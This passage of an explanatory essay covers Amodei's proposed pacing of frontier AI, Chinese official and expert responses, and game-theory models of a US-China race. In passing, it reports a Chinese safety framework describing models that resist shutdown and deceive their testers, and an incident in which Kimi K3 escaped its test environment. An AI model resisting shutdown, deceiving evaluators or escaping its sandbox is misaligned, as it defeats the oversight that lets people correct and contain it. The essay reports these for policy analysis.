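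He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI might misbehave. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

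Amodei and Altman both published further essays on 30 November. Amodei's set out five principles for American law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* both describe:

- Companies would assess the risks when they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
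- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose any thresholds.

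The fourth principle is Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

Anthropic was already trying a 14-day version. It had also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller research projects. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman said in an essay that OpenAI had slowed its internal work too, and that this had hurt its competitive position. The Journal's account of the essay mentions no request to China.

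Other American labs kept developing frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, points out that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

### What Amodei wanted from China

According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei's third step has four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thought a full pause "unlikely". He took the Cold War talks on strategic arms (SALT) as a model for a limit on recursive self-improvement.

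The New Indian Express has a good objection to this comparison. Governments could count missiles by satellite, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Amodei intends embedded evaluators to check whether labs keep their promises. That could work between American companies, but an agreement between China and the United States would require each country to let outsiders into its most valuable labs.

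Amodei also made requests about China that did not need Chinese agreement. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him urging Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. Chinese frontier labs rely heavily on that access, so losing it would probably slow them considerably.

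According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, Amodei also wanted action against distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in November Amodei backed three bills on export controls.

Amodei had argued for chip controls long before he argued for a slowdown. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he wrote that the controls served to keep democratic nations "at the forefront of AI development". Soon afterwards, in the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared very powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all Nobel-level experts in every field. Such a country would be much stronger in science, business, intelligence and defence. If AI has that effect, a lead of a few months could matter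 a great deal.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a marginal advantage in one model would lead to military domination, and asks why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

The September essay gave the chip controls a second purpose. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Amodei therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible", to give democracies room to be careful. His slowdown and chip controls are parts of one plan, and Chinese critics treated them that way.

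### The first replies from Beijing

The state-backed Global Times replied in a commentary on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay, calling Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety. According to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, the paper accused him of wanting to choke China's development first to widen the gap, and then open conditional talks with Beijing about slowing down. Stan notes that the commentary circulated on WeChat, so it had Chinese readers as well as foreign ones.

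The editorial used the danger that people might lose control of AI as an argument for including China. It warned that shutting China out of global innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control".

On Monday the paper published criticism of Amodei from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

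Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at a Shenzhen institute, suspected a commercial motive behind Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*, he argues that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and listed on the Nasdaq in November. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, so investors apparently did not object to it. But Amodei's warning could be correct even if Anthropic profits from it, and the rules he proposed would also bind Anthropic.

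The official reply was milder. On 14 September, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about calls to slow frontier AI and the claim that a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world. According to Mint, Guo answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and help nobody. Forbes BiH notes that he did not comment directly on the proposals to slow down.

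It isn't clear what Guo meant by fearmongering, because the question combined two subjects. He may have meant warnings about China more than warnings about AI, since his complaints about confrontation and vicious competition concern foreign policy. On the same day, the standards committee TC260 released the third edition of its safety framework, which describes models that resist shutdown and deceive their testers. Guo's remark is therefore poor evidence that Beijing thinks the danger from AI is imaginary.

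Stan also reports, citing the Global Times, that China's commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof" that America wants technological hegemony in AI. The Tribune's account of the Global Times coverage doesn't mention the ministry, so the attribution is uncertain.

BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of an analysis in The Guardian, reports the research group Omdia's view that Beijing sees the American calls as an attempt to secure an advantage. The Global Times certainly saw them that way. But the calls came from companies, so Beijing had no official American proposal to accept or reject. President Trump dismissed the worries as a "hoax" on the same day that Guo spoke. Agreeing with Amodei would have meant restraining Chinese labs while the American government refused to restrain its own.

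### A DeepSeek engineer and the silence of company heads

On 13 September, after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published an unusually frank personal blog post about the race. The post went viral, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. The release prompted the post, so Liu was not necessarily answering Amodei's essay of the day before.

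Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips. He expects AI to do this as well as he can within six months or a year. He keeps working because, as he wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race." He reasons that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies would still develop models that would end his career.

Amodei reasons about countries much as Liu does about companies. Both think that holding back alone would achieve little, because competitors would carry on. Someone in Liu's position might welcome a slowdown that everyone had to observe, but Liu doesn't ask for one in the translated passages.

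Liu explains why he would distrust a slowdown led by Anthropic. He imagines two futures: communism with plenty for everyone, or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources. He thinks the second would follow if Anthropic permanently controlled the best AI, so for him a slowdown that kept Anthropic in front would itself be dangerous. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so.

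Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not advocated slowing down as a safety measure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. This fits what they say at product launches and investor meetings. They may also have kept quiet in September out of prudence, because state media had already called the slowdown proposal hostile to China.

Some senior Chinese scientists had supported stronger measures before Amodei did. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, for example, signed the 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. That call did not link restraint to keeping China behind.

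### The Hong Kong forum

The most detailed Chinese answer came on 2 December, two days after the second round of American essays, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore organised the forum jointly, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The speakers were senior academics with ties to the state, but they did not speak for the government or the companies.

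Gao Wen, whose name is on a 2021 paper about AGI risk, argued that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy rather than curb progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, instead of powerful people with vested interests. He pointed out that civil aviation combines strict safety rules with steady innovation, and called for mandatory incident reports.

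Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, thought recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, and The Free Press Journal reports that the panel agreed the industry was dealing with it. Xue cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. But according to DonanımHaber, he favored continued attention to how models behave over slowing their development.

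| Subject | American proposal | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | Slow the improvement of frontier models | Gao and Gong reject this |
| AI that helps to build its successors | Wait 60–90 days before using a much stronger model for this | Xue would watch models' behaviour; Gao would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals |
| Dangerous models | Let regulators block training, internal use or release | Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits |
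| Incidents | Require companies to report serious ones | Gong also wants mandatory reports |
| Outside evaluators | Give them permanent access to each company | No position reported from the forum |
| Chips | Tighten export controls on China | The Global Times rejects this |
| Talks between the two countries | Coordinate where compliance can be checked | Gao and Gong want cooperation |

Gong and Amodei agree most clearly on incident reports. Both also use aviation as an example. Gong uses it to show that strict rules need not stop innovation, while Amodei, Diario TI reports, uses it to argue that compliance must be compulsory. An aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft until its maker fixes a fault, which is close to the power Amodei wants regulators to have over AI models.

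Gong also said that AI is a human-built engineering system and not an uncontrollable natural force. Amodei worries that people don't understand what they have built. He wrote in his September essay that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models", in a passage TechRadar quotes. If he is right, a frontier model is less like an airliner, whose designers can explain how its parts work, and Gong's analogy is less reassuring.

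Gao's exceptions are harder to compare with Amodei's rules. A model might help design a more capable successor without rewriting its own goals or doing anything its makers had not intended. Amodei's waiting period would apply to that model, but Gao's restriction might not. Liang Wenfeng's plan for DeepSeek, in which each model helps build the next, could go ahead under Gao's rule as long as the models stayed within their design.

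Xue's warning makes Gao's rule harder to apply. If a company can't tell beforehand when its model will exceed its limits, a regulator can't easily identify which systems to restrict until somebody has trained and tested them. Time to study a new model before using it would help, which is also Amodei's reason for his waiting period. Xue's premise supports this conclusion, though he did not draw it himself.

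Gong's preference for market forces has a similar problem. He is right to be wary of chief executives who have shares to sell, but those executives are also part of the market, and competition was already pushing Chinese companies to release agents as fast as they could. A rule based on evidence would need someone other than the companies to collect the evidence, whether or not the rule slowed anyone down.

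### Would a slowdown protect the American lead?

The proposals partly support the objection in the Global Times. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He also wanted to coordinate on safety while keeping the export controls, so he was not offering China chips in exchange for restraint.

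But America would lose some of its lead if it slowed down and China didn't. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay used up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead for that one model. This helped Chinese competitors slightly, though Google and other American labs may have gained more.

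The effect of an American slowdown on Chinese AI would depend on how America slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its labs could not follow the Americans. Chinese labs follow by, among other things, distilling American models and using methods that American labs have already proven.

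- If Washington limited computing power or the use of AI in AI research, the American lead would shrink but probably not disappear.
- If American labs developed models at the same speed but held them back for longer before release, Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. The gap might stay about the same or even widen.

These estimates are rough, and nobody has tried either policy on a large scale. They suggest the second policy could hold back Chinese labs even if its American supporters cared only about safety. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the first policy, because it would restrict how an American lab used its own model for research.

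Amodei explicitly meant the chip controls, unlike the slowdown, to keep America ahead. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. The Global Times was therefore right about the plan as a whole but wrong to treat the slowdown as mere cover for it. A Chinese official could reject the chip controls and still accept the case for a waiting period in both countries.

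Amodei answered that America must not be "naive". He thought Beijing could gain geopolitical dominance if America limited its own AI and China did not do the same. On CBS News he called this possibility the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. In November, according to thezvi, he added that America had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This may reassure an American senator, but a Chinese reader could take it as confirmation that American caution depends on China staying behind.

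Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead America would need to be before it felt comfortable slowing down, but nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Without that threshold, Amodei's second step might never lead to his third, and China could spend years under tighter controls while it waited for serious talks.

An equal slowdown in both countries would also tend to leave China in second place for as long as it lasted. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it there permanently. He wants America to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat would make refusing a deal worse for China, but it would also give the Global Times more evidence of a plan to contain China.

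In a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci suggests starting from the losses both countries fear. Falcucci thinks Amodei's description of China as "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" makes it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate. Politer wording would probably help a little, but it would not remove the dispute over chips, which is more about power than tone.

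### The dialogue and the incident channel

After the September summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. This was a more modest agreement than a slowdown or an arms treaty. Sources quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times had said that officials planned to discuss the safety risks of frontier AI in mid-September, ahead of the summit scheduled for 24 September.

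The United States and China used different names for the talks. Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026) gave the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and reported that the next exchange was due by November. Beijing's statement used the plainer "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026).

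The governments came closest to Amodei's plan on the incident mechanism, although he gave it little space. The New Indian Express counted one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing in his September essay, and three paragraphs on chips. Sharing incident data is an easier first step than a speed limit, because a country can report an accident without slowing its labs or opening them to inspectors.

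By December it was unclear whether either arrangement was working. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. Officials may have met less publicly.

The Hong Kong panellists still saw the two arrangements as the best opportunity for cooperation. Gong wanted the two countries to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. This would take work, because although almost any definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, one limited to incidents that cause damage would exclude Kimi K3's escape from its test environment, even though a harmless escape may be the best warning either government gets.

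## How the difference affects the race between the United States and China

Amodei wants America to slow down only as far as its lead over China allows, and Gao Wen rejects a general slowdown. Whether the two countries could agree to build AGI more carefully depends partly on how dangerous each thinks AGI is, and partly on what each thinks the other believes about the danger. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

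### Two games

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between racing to AGI and holding back. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this choice looks to people who want their own country to race. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
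|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. America does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back would not solve the problem, because each side would gain by breaking it.

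The table leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of what it builds. Suppose both governments believe that any race has a one-in-ten chance of ending in loss of control, and that this would be worth −10 to both of them, whoever caused it. Racing alone is then worth 4 nine times out of ten and −10 the tenth time, which averages 2.6. The same calculation for the other cells gives a new table:

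| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| **US races** | 2.6, −1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

America now does better by matching China's choice, whether that is to hold back or to race. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, in which each side would slow down if it were sure that the other would. The added numbers are invented, but the change doesn't require an extreme view of the danger, since with these payoffs it happens at any chance of losing control above about 7 per cent.

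The more worried each side is about the risk, the less confident it needs to be that the other will hold back. At a one-in-ten risk, America should hold back only if it is at least 82 per cent confident that China will. At a one-in-five risk, 47 per cent is enough.

It doesn't help much if only one government sees the danger. If Beijing sees it and Washington doesn't, Washington still acts on the payoffs in the first table and races. Beijing can predict this, so it races too, because racing then gets it 0.8 instead of −1. The result may be the same if both see the danger but neither knows that the other does. Xi's remarks about loss of control can therefore reassure Washington only if people there believe he means them, and Trump's dismissal of the worries as a "hoax" gives Beijing a reason to expect America to race.

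Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. People want to win the race because they expect superintelligence to defeat any rival's army. But a system that powerful would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to get that far ahead would leave little time to develop controls.

They also show why recognising the danger may not be enough. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will build it. A credible agreement could change their minds by lowering the chance that China will build one.

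Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go less far in their own revised table. They lower the value of a race between the two countries because of the risks, and the value of racing alone because they doubt it would bring world domination. Racing alone then scores 3, the same as mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but in their table it is still never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. The case for restraint requires racing alone to score below 3.

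*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier conclusion that rivals may race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The second table shows one way this could happen. If America is certain that China will race, it faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it races or not, so changing −10 to −100 would not affect its choice. This assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If they are more dangerous, America can reduce the risk by holding back even when China doesn't.

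In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect countries to keep accelerating until they can base coordination on common knowledge of the risks. To simplify the mathematics, their model assumes that both countries see the risks in the same way, which leaves out the difference between Amodei's view and the Chinese government's. Chinese officials do speak of losing control, but they expect regulation to keep up. A government that thinks good rules can cut the risk from one in ten to one in a hundred is back in the prisoner's dilemma, even though it worries about the same danger.

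### How rivals trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take a race for granted and ask how much safety the competitors will give up to win it. Their model has three main quantities:

- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than taking risks.
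- **Safety effort**, *s*, runs from 0 to 1. It slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It is also the probability that the winner's AI doesn't cause a disaster.
- **Enmity**, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

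Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, and suppose both have chosen the same safety effort. One of them considers cutting its effort by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a half chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its effort when the gain equals the cost:

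*s* = µ/(2*e*)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(2*e*). If µ is at least 2*e*, both teams choose full safety and the probability is zero.

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity *e* | Safety effort *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the enmity in the first row reduces the chance of disaster to zero. The zero is an artefact of the model, since no real lab can be perfectly safe, but less enmity plausibly does lower the risk. Adding teams raises it, and with five teams and the first row's values, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. That is a reason not to treat the race as a contest between two players, because Google and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with DeepSeek.

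If the teams know one another's capabilities, the 50 per cent in the first row rises to 67 per cent. The leading team then sets its safety effort at its lead divided by the level of enmity, so it takes few precautions in a close race and full precautions when it is far ahead. This partly supports Amodei's argument that a larger American lead would leave room for caution. But chip controls may also make the two countries more hostile. If the controls doubled both America's lead and the enmity, the leader would take no more precautions than before.

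The model leaves out much of what matters between the United States and China. In the model, both teams feel the same enmity, and each chooses its safety effort only once. Neither can pause, copy the other or sell anything before the race ends. Abraham and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why countries invest in the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that neither team can see that its rival has stopped and respond to it, which an agreement to slow down would require.

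### How far behind China is

R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that the American lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. ChinaTalk put it at six or seven months, and Amodei has said that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

Estimates of the gap vary partly because they compare different models. Most outsiders can only compare released models. If an American lab keeps its best model private for three months of testing, the public gap shrinks even though Chinese labs have done nothing new. An estimate that includes private models might be better, but few people have the information to make one.

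The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Labs can prepare for well-known benchmarks, and Zhang Chi's former team at ByteDance cared mainly about its benchmark scores. A Chinese model may therefore come close to an American one on a familiar test and do much worse on unfamiliar work. The gap may also differ between hacking and mathematics. Analysts who start with a difference in scores must then convert it into months, and the same difference represents less time when models are improving quickly.

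A single figure also leaves out most of what each country does with AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects America to stay ahead in the most capable models and China to innovate faster in robots and driverless vehicles. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a clip played on the same podcast that China was "trailing substantially", but he has political reasons to describe America's lead as large.

### What a slower leader gives up

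Suppose the gap is four months, meaning China would need four months at full speed to match America's current models. If America drops to half speed and China continues at full speed, China gains half a month every month, so the gap closes in eight months.

During those eight months America does four months' worth of development, so its safety researchers gain four months. If America stopped completely, China would catch up in four months, and the researchers would again gain four months. No matter how America slows down, it can't gain more time than the length of its lead before China catches up. With a lead of six to 12 months, America could gain at most a year if it slowed down without China, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two.

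The calculation changes if China's speed depends partly on America's. Suppose half of China's speed comes from distillation and copying methods that American labs have already tested. When America drops to half speed, China drops to three-quarters. It now closes the gap by only a quarter of a month each month and needs 16 months to catch up, which gives American safety researchers eight extra months. If China depended entirely on following America, it would also drop to half speed and never catch up.

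The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, and it would change as the gap narrowed and left less to copy. Theft could also change it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that American labs can't yet reliably stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's parameters. Because a thief doesn't have to wait for a release, America's newest work could be copied even if it slowed its public releases.

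China's refusal to slow down while it is behind doesn't mean that it would refuse once it caught up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The further the best model gets ahead of that research, the more likely a shared disaster becomes. If the danger is great enough, the companies can settle into a pattern without a signed agreement. In this pattern, the follower races, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. Once the two companies are level, both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research.

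Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are less hopeful about equal rivals in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They assume that a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that each country chooses once between racing and pausing. In their model, a leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it, but both countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. As the countries become more afraid of losing control, each first becomes willing to pause if it expects the other to (an assurance game), and eventually to pause whatever the other does. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence.

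The two models give different results for equal rivals largely because only Fudenberg and Koh let each side see and respond to what the other does. If the United States and China could do this, a narrower gap might make restraint easier. Otherwise, the months in which China is about to catch up may be the most dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on both sides knowing how far safety research has progressed, and experts in the two countries don't agree on that.

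### How each side uses the other's words

American technology companies have found the idea of a race with China very useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back several years. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

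In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The website carried a warning that the bill would help China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the AI policy proposals it sent the Trump administration, including in its argument for looser copyright rules on training data. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". At the time he ran Scale AI, which had large Pentagon contracts. These people may believe what they say about China, but they also profit from saying it.

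Trump has made beating China an argument against restrictions at home. His 2025 AI Action Plan begins by describing a race for "global dominance" and calls for fewer regulatory barriers and faster construction of data centres. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". But Trump has also said America is far ahead. If he is right, America can spare some time to test its models.

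Trump's officials don't all mean a race to AGI when they talk about a race with China. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defines winning as the world using American technology instead of China's. Selling China more chips could help America move towards that goal, but Amodei wants America to sell it fewer.

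Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the same argument, citing Wu Yongming's roadmap to superintelligence to argue that a ban in America alone would give China an advantage. They place Wu's announcement shortly after the October 2025 call for a ban, but he gave the speech in September, so he can't have been responding to the call. His speech was about Alibaba's plans and is little evidence of whether Beijing would refuse a mutual ban.

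Western worries about AGI may have slowed Chinese labs more through US policy than through anything the labs' staff read. Transformer reports that concern about AGI, and the belief that the first country to build it would dominate permanently, partly drove the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was among the people connected with the controls. The administration also had military reasons, so it is hard to say how much these ideas about AGI contributed. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also supported some of the organisations involved.

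A 2024 essay by Amodei makes Chinese suspicion easier to understand. It proposed that a group of allied countries restrict their rivals' access to chips, use AI to gain a military advantage and offer a share of the benefits to countries that became more democratic. A Chinese official who reads that essay before Amodei's call for a slowdown can reasonably wonder whether the slowdown serves the same purpose.

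The race argument also weakens people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Chan thinks the chip controls have slowed Chinese labs for now but have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Edelman asks whether the restrictions strengthened economic nationalists in Beijing, though he admits we may never know.

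### Is China racing to AGI?

Chan thinks China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but mainly wants to use it throughout the economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the AI Plus plan continues the party's long habit of asking what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. The plan doesn't mention AGI. The current Five-Year Plan does, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it. The NDRC has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. Transformer adds that the government hasn't tried to centralise the country's computing power, which a large state project to build AGI would probably require.

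Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race to decisive dominance a dangerous fiction. One danger is that believing it could make it true. In the second table, America would hold back if it expected China to do the same. If it wrongly expects China to race, it will race, and China will then have good reason to race too.

Wang, Burgum and the American Enterprise Institute are among those who do see a race. Wang once told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. Aschenbrenner makes a slightly different claim, that the Communist Party will recognize the importance of AGI and then compete for it. That could happen even if today's plans are about factories and hospitals. Edelman agrees with Chan that the word "race" oversimplifies, but thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into Chinese politics and economics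 than into American policy.

The best evidence for a race comes from the companies, especially Liang Wenfeng's plans for DeepSeek and Wu's for Alibaba. Chinese labs spend far less than American ones. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending is weak evidence of low ambition when a lab can't get the chips or money it wants.

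Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had started yet. They pointed to low government investment in frontier models, the movement of researchers between countries and the large number of open-weight models. This evidence is weaker now that a national fund owns a small stake in DeepSeek, Beijing has barred some AI executives from leaving the country and some of the best Chinese models are no longer open.

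Several Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI quickly, but there is no good public evidence that the state has a programme to get there first. Much the same is true of the United States, where the strongest push also comes from companies and some officials doubt that AGI is near. If the lack of a state AGI project means that China isn't racing, then by the same reasoning the United States isn't racing either. The Chinese government could probably stop its companies more easily than the US government could, but nobody knows whether it would want to if it came to see AGI as decisive.

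### Agreements with and without shared beliefs

The United States and China can agree on some things without agreeing about AGI. They can report incidents to each other as long as both think a warning about a misbehaving agent is useful. Biden and Xi agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, and they didn't have to settle whether machines will surpass humans to do so. Edelman worries that a military accident involving AI could turn into a war before officials work out what happened. An agreement on how to communicate after such an accident would help even if AI never got much better than it is now.

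A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would need a little more agreement. Each government would have to believe that models can give terrorists real help, but it could believe this without worrying that a model might escape human control.

A waiting period before a lab uses a powerful model to build its successor would be much harder to agree on. Its main drawback is that it slows development, so both governments would have to think recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify the delay. They might still have different reasons. Beijing could accept a wait because it wants time to check that a model obeys the party, while Washington might care more about cyberattacks. Each would also need to understand why the other thinks the delay is worthwhile.

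A ban on superintelligence would require the most agreement, because each country would have to give up something that its companies describe as enormously valuable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Those conditions would exist outside the model only if governments took the risks seriously.

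Deterrence also depends on shared beliefs. The version in *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats to sabotage a rival's data centres. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, this works only if each side already knows that its rival considers such a project intolerable. If officials in Beijing see a new data centre as much like a power station, they may not realise that Washington sees it as a reason to attack.

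Such a mistake could have severe consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

### What verification would require

A slowdown would need much closer checking than an exchange of incident reports would. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

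In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when rivals can't immediately see each other stop. If detection is too slow, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because neither can expect the other to respond in time. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can also tempt each side to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, so that neither wants to stop first.

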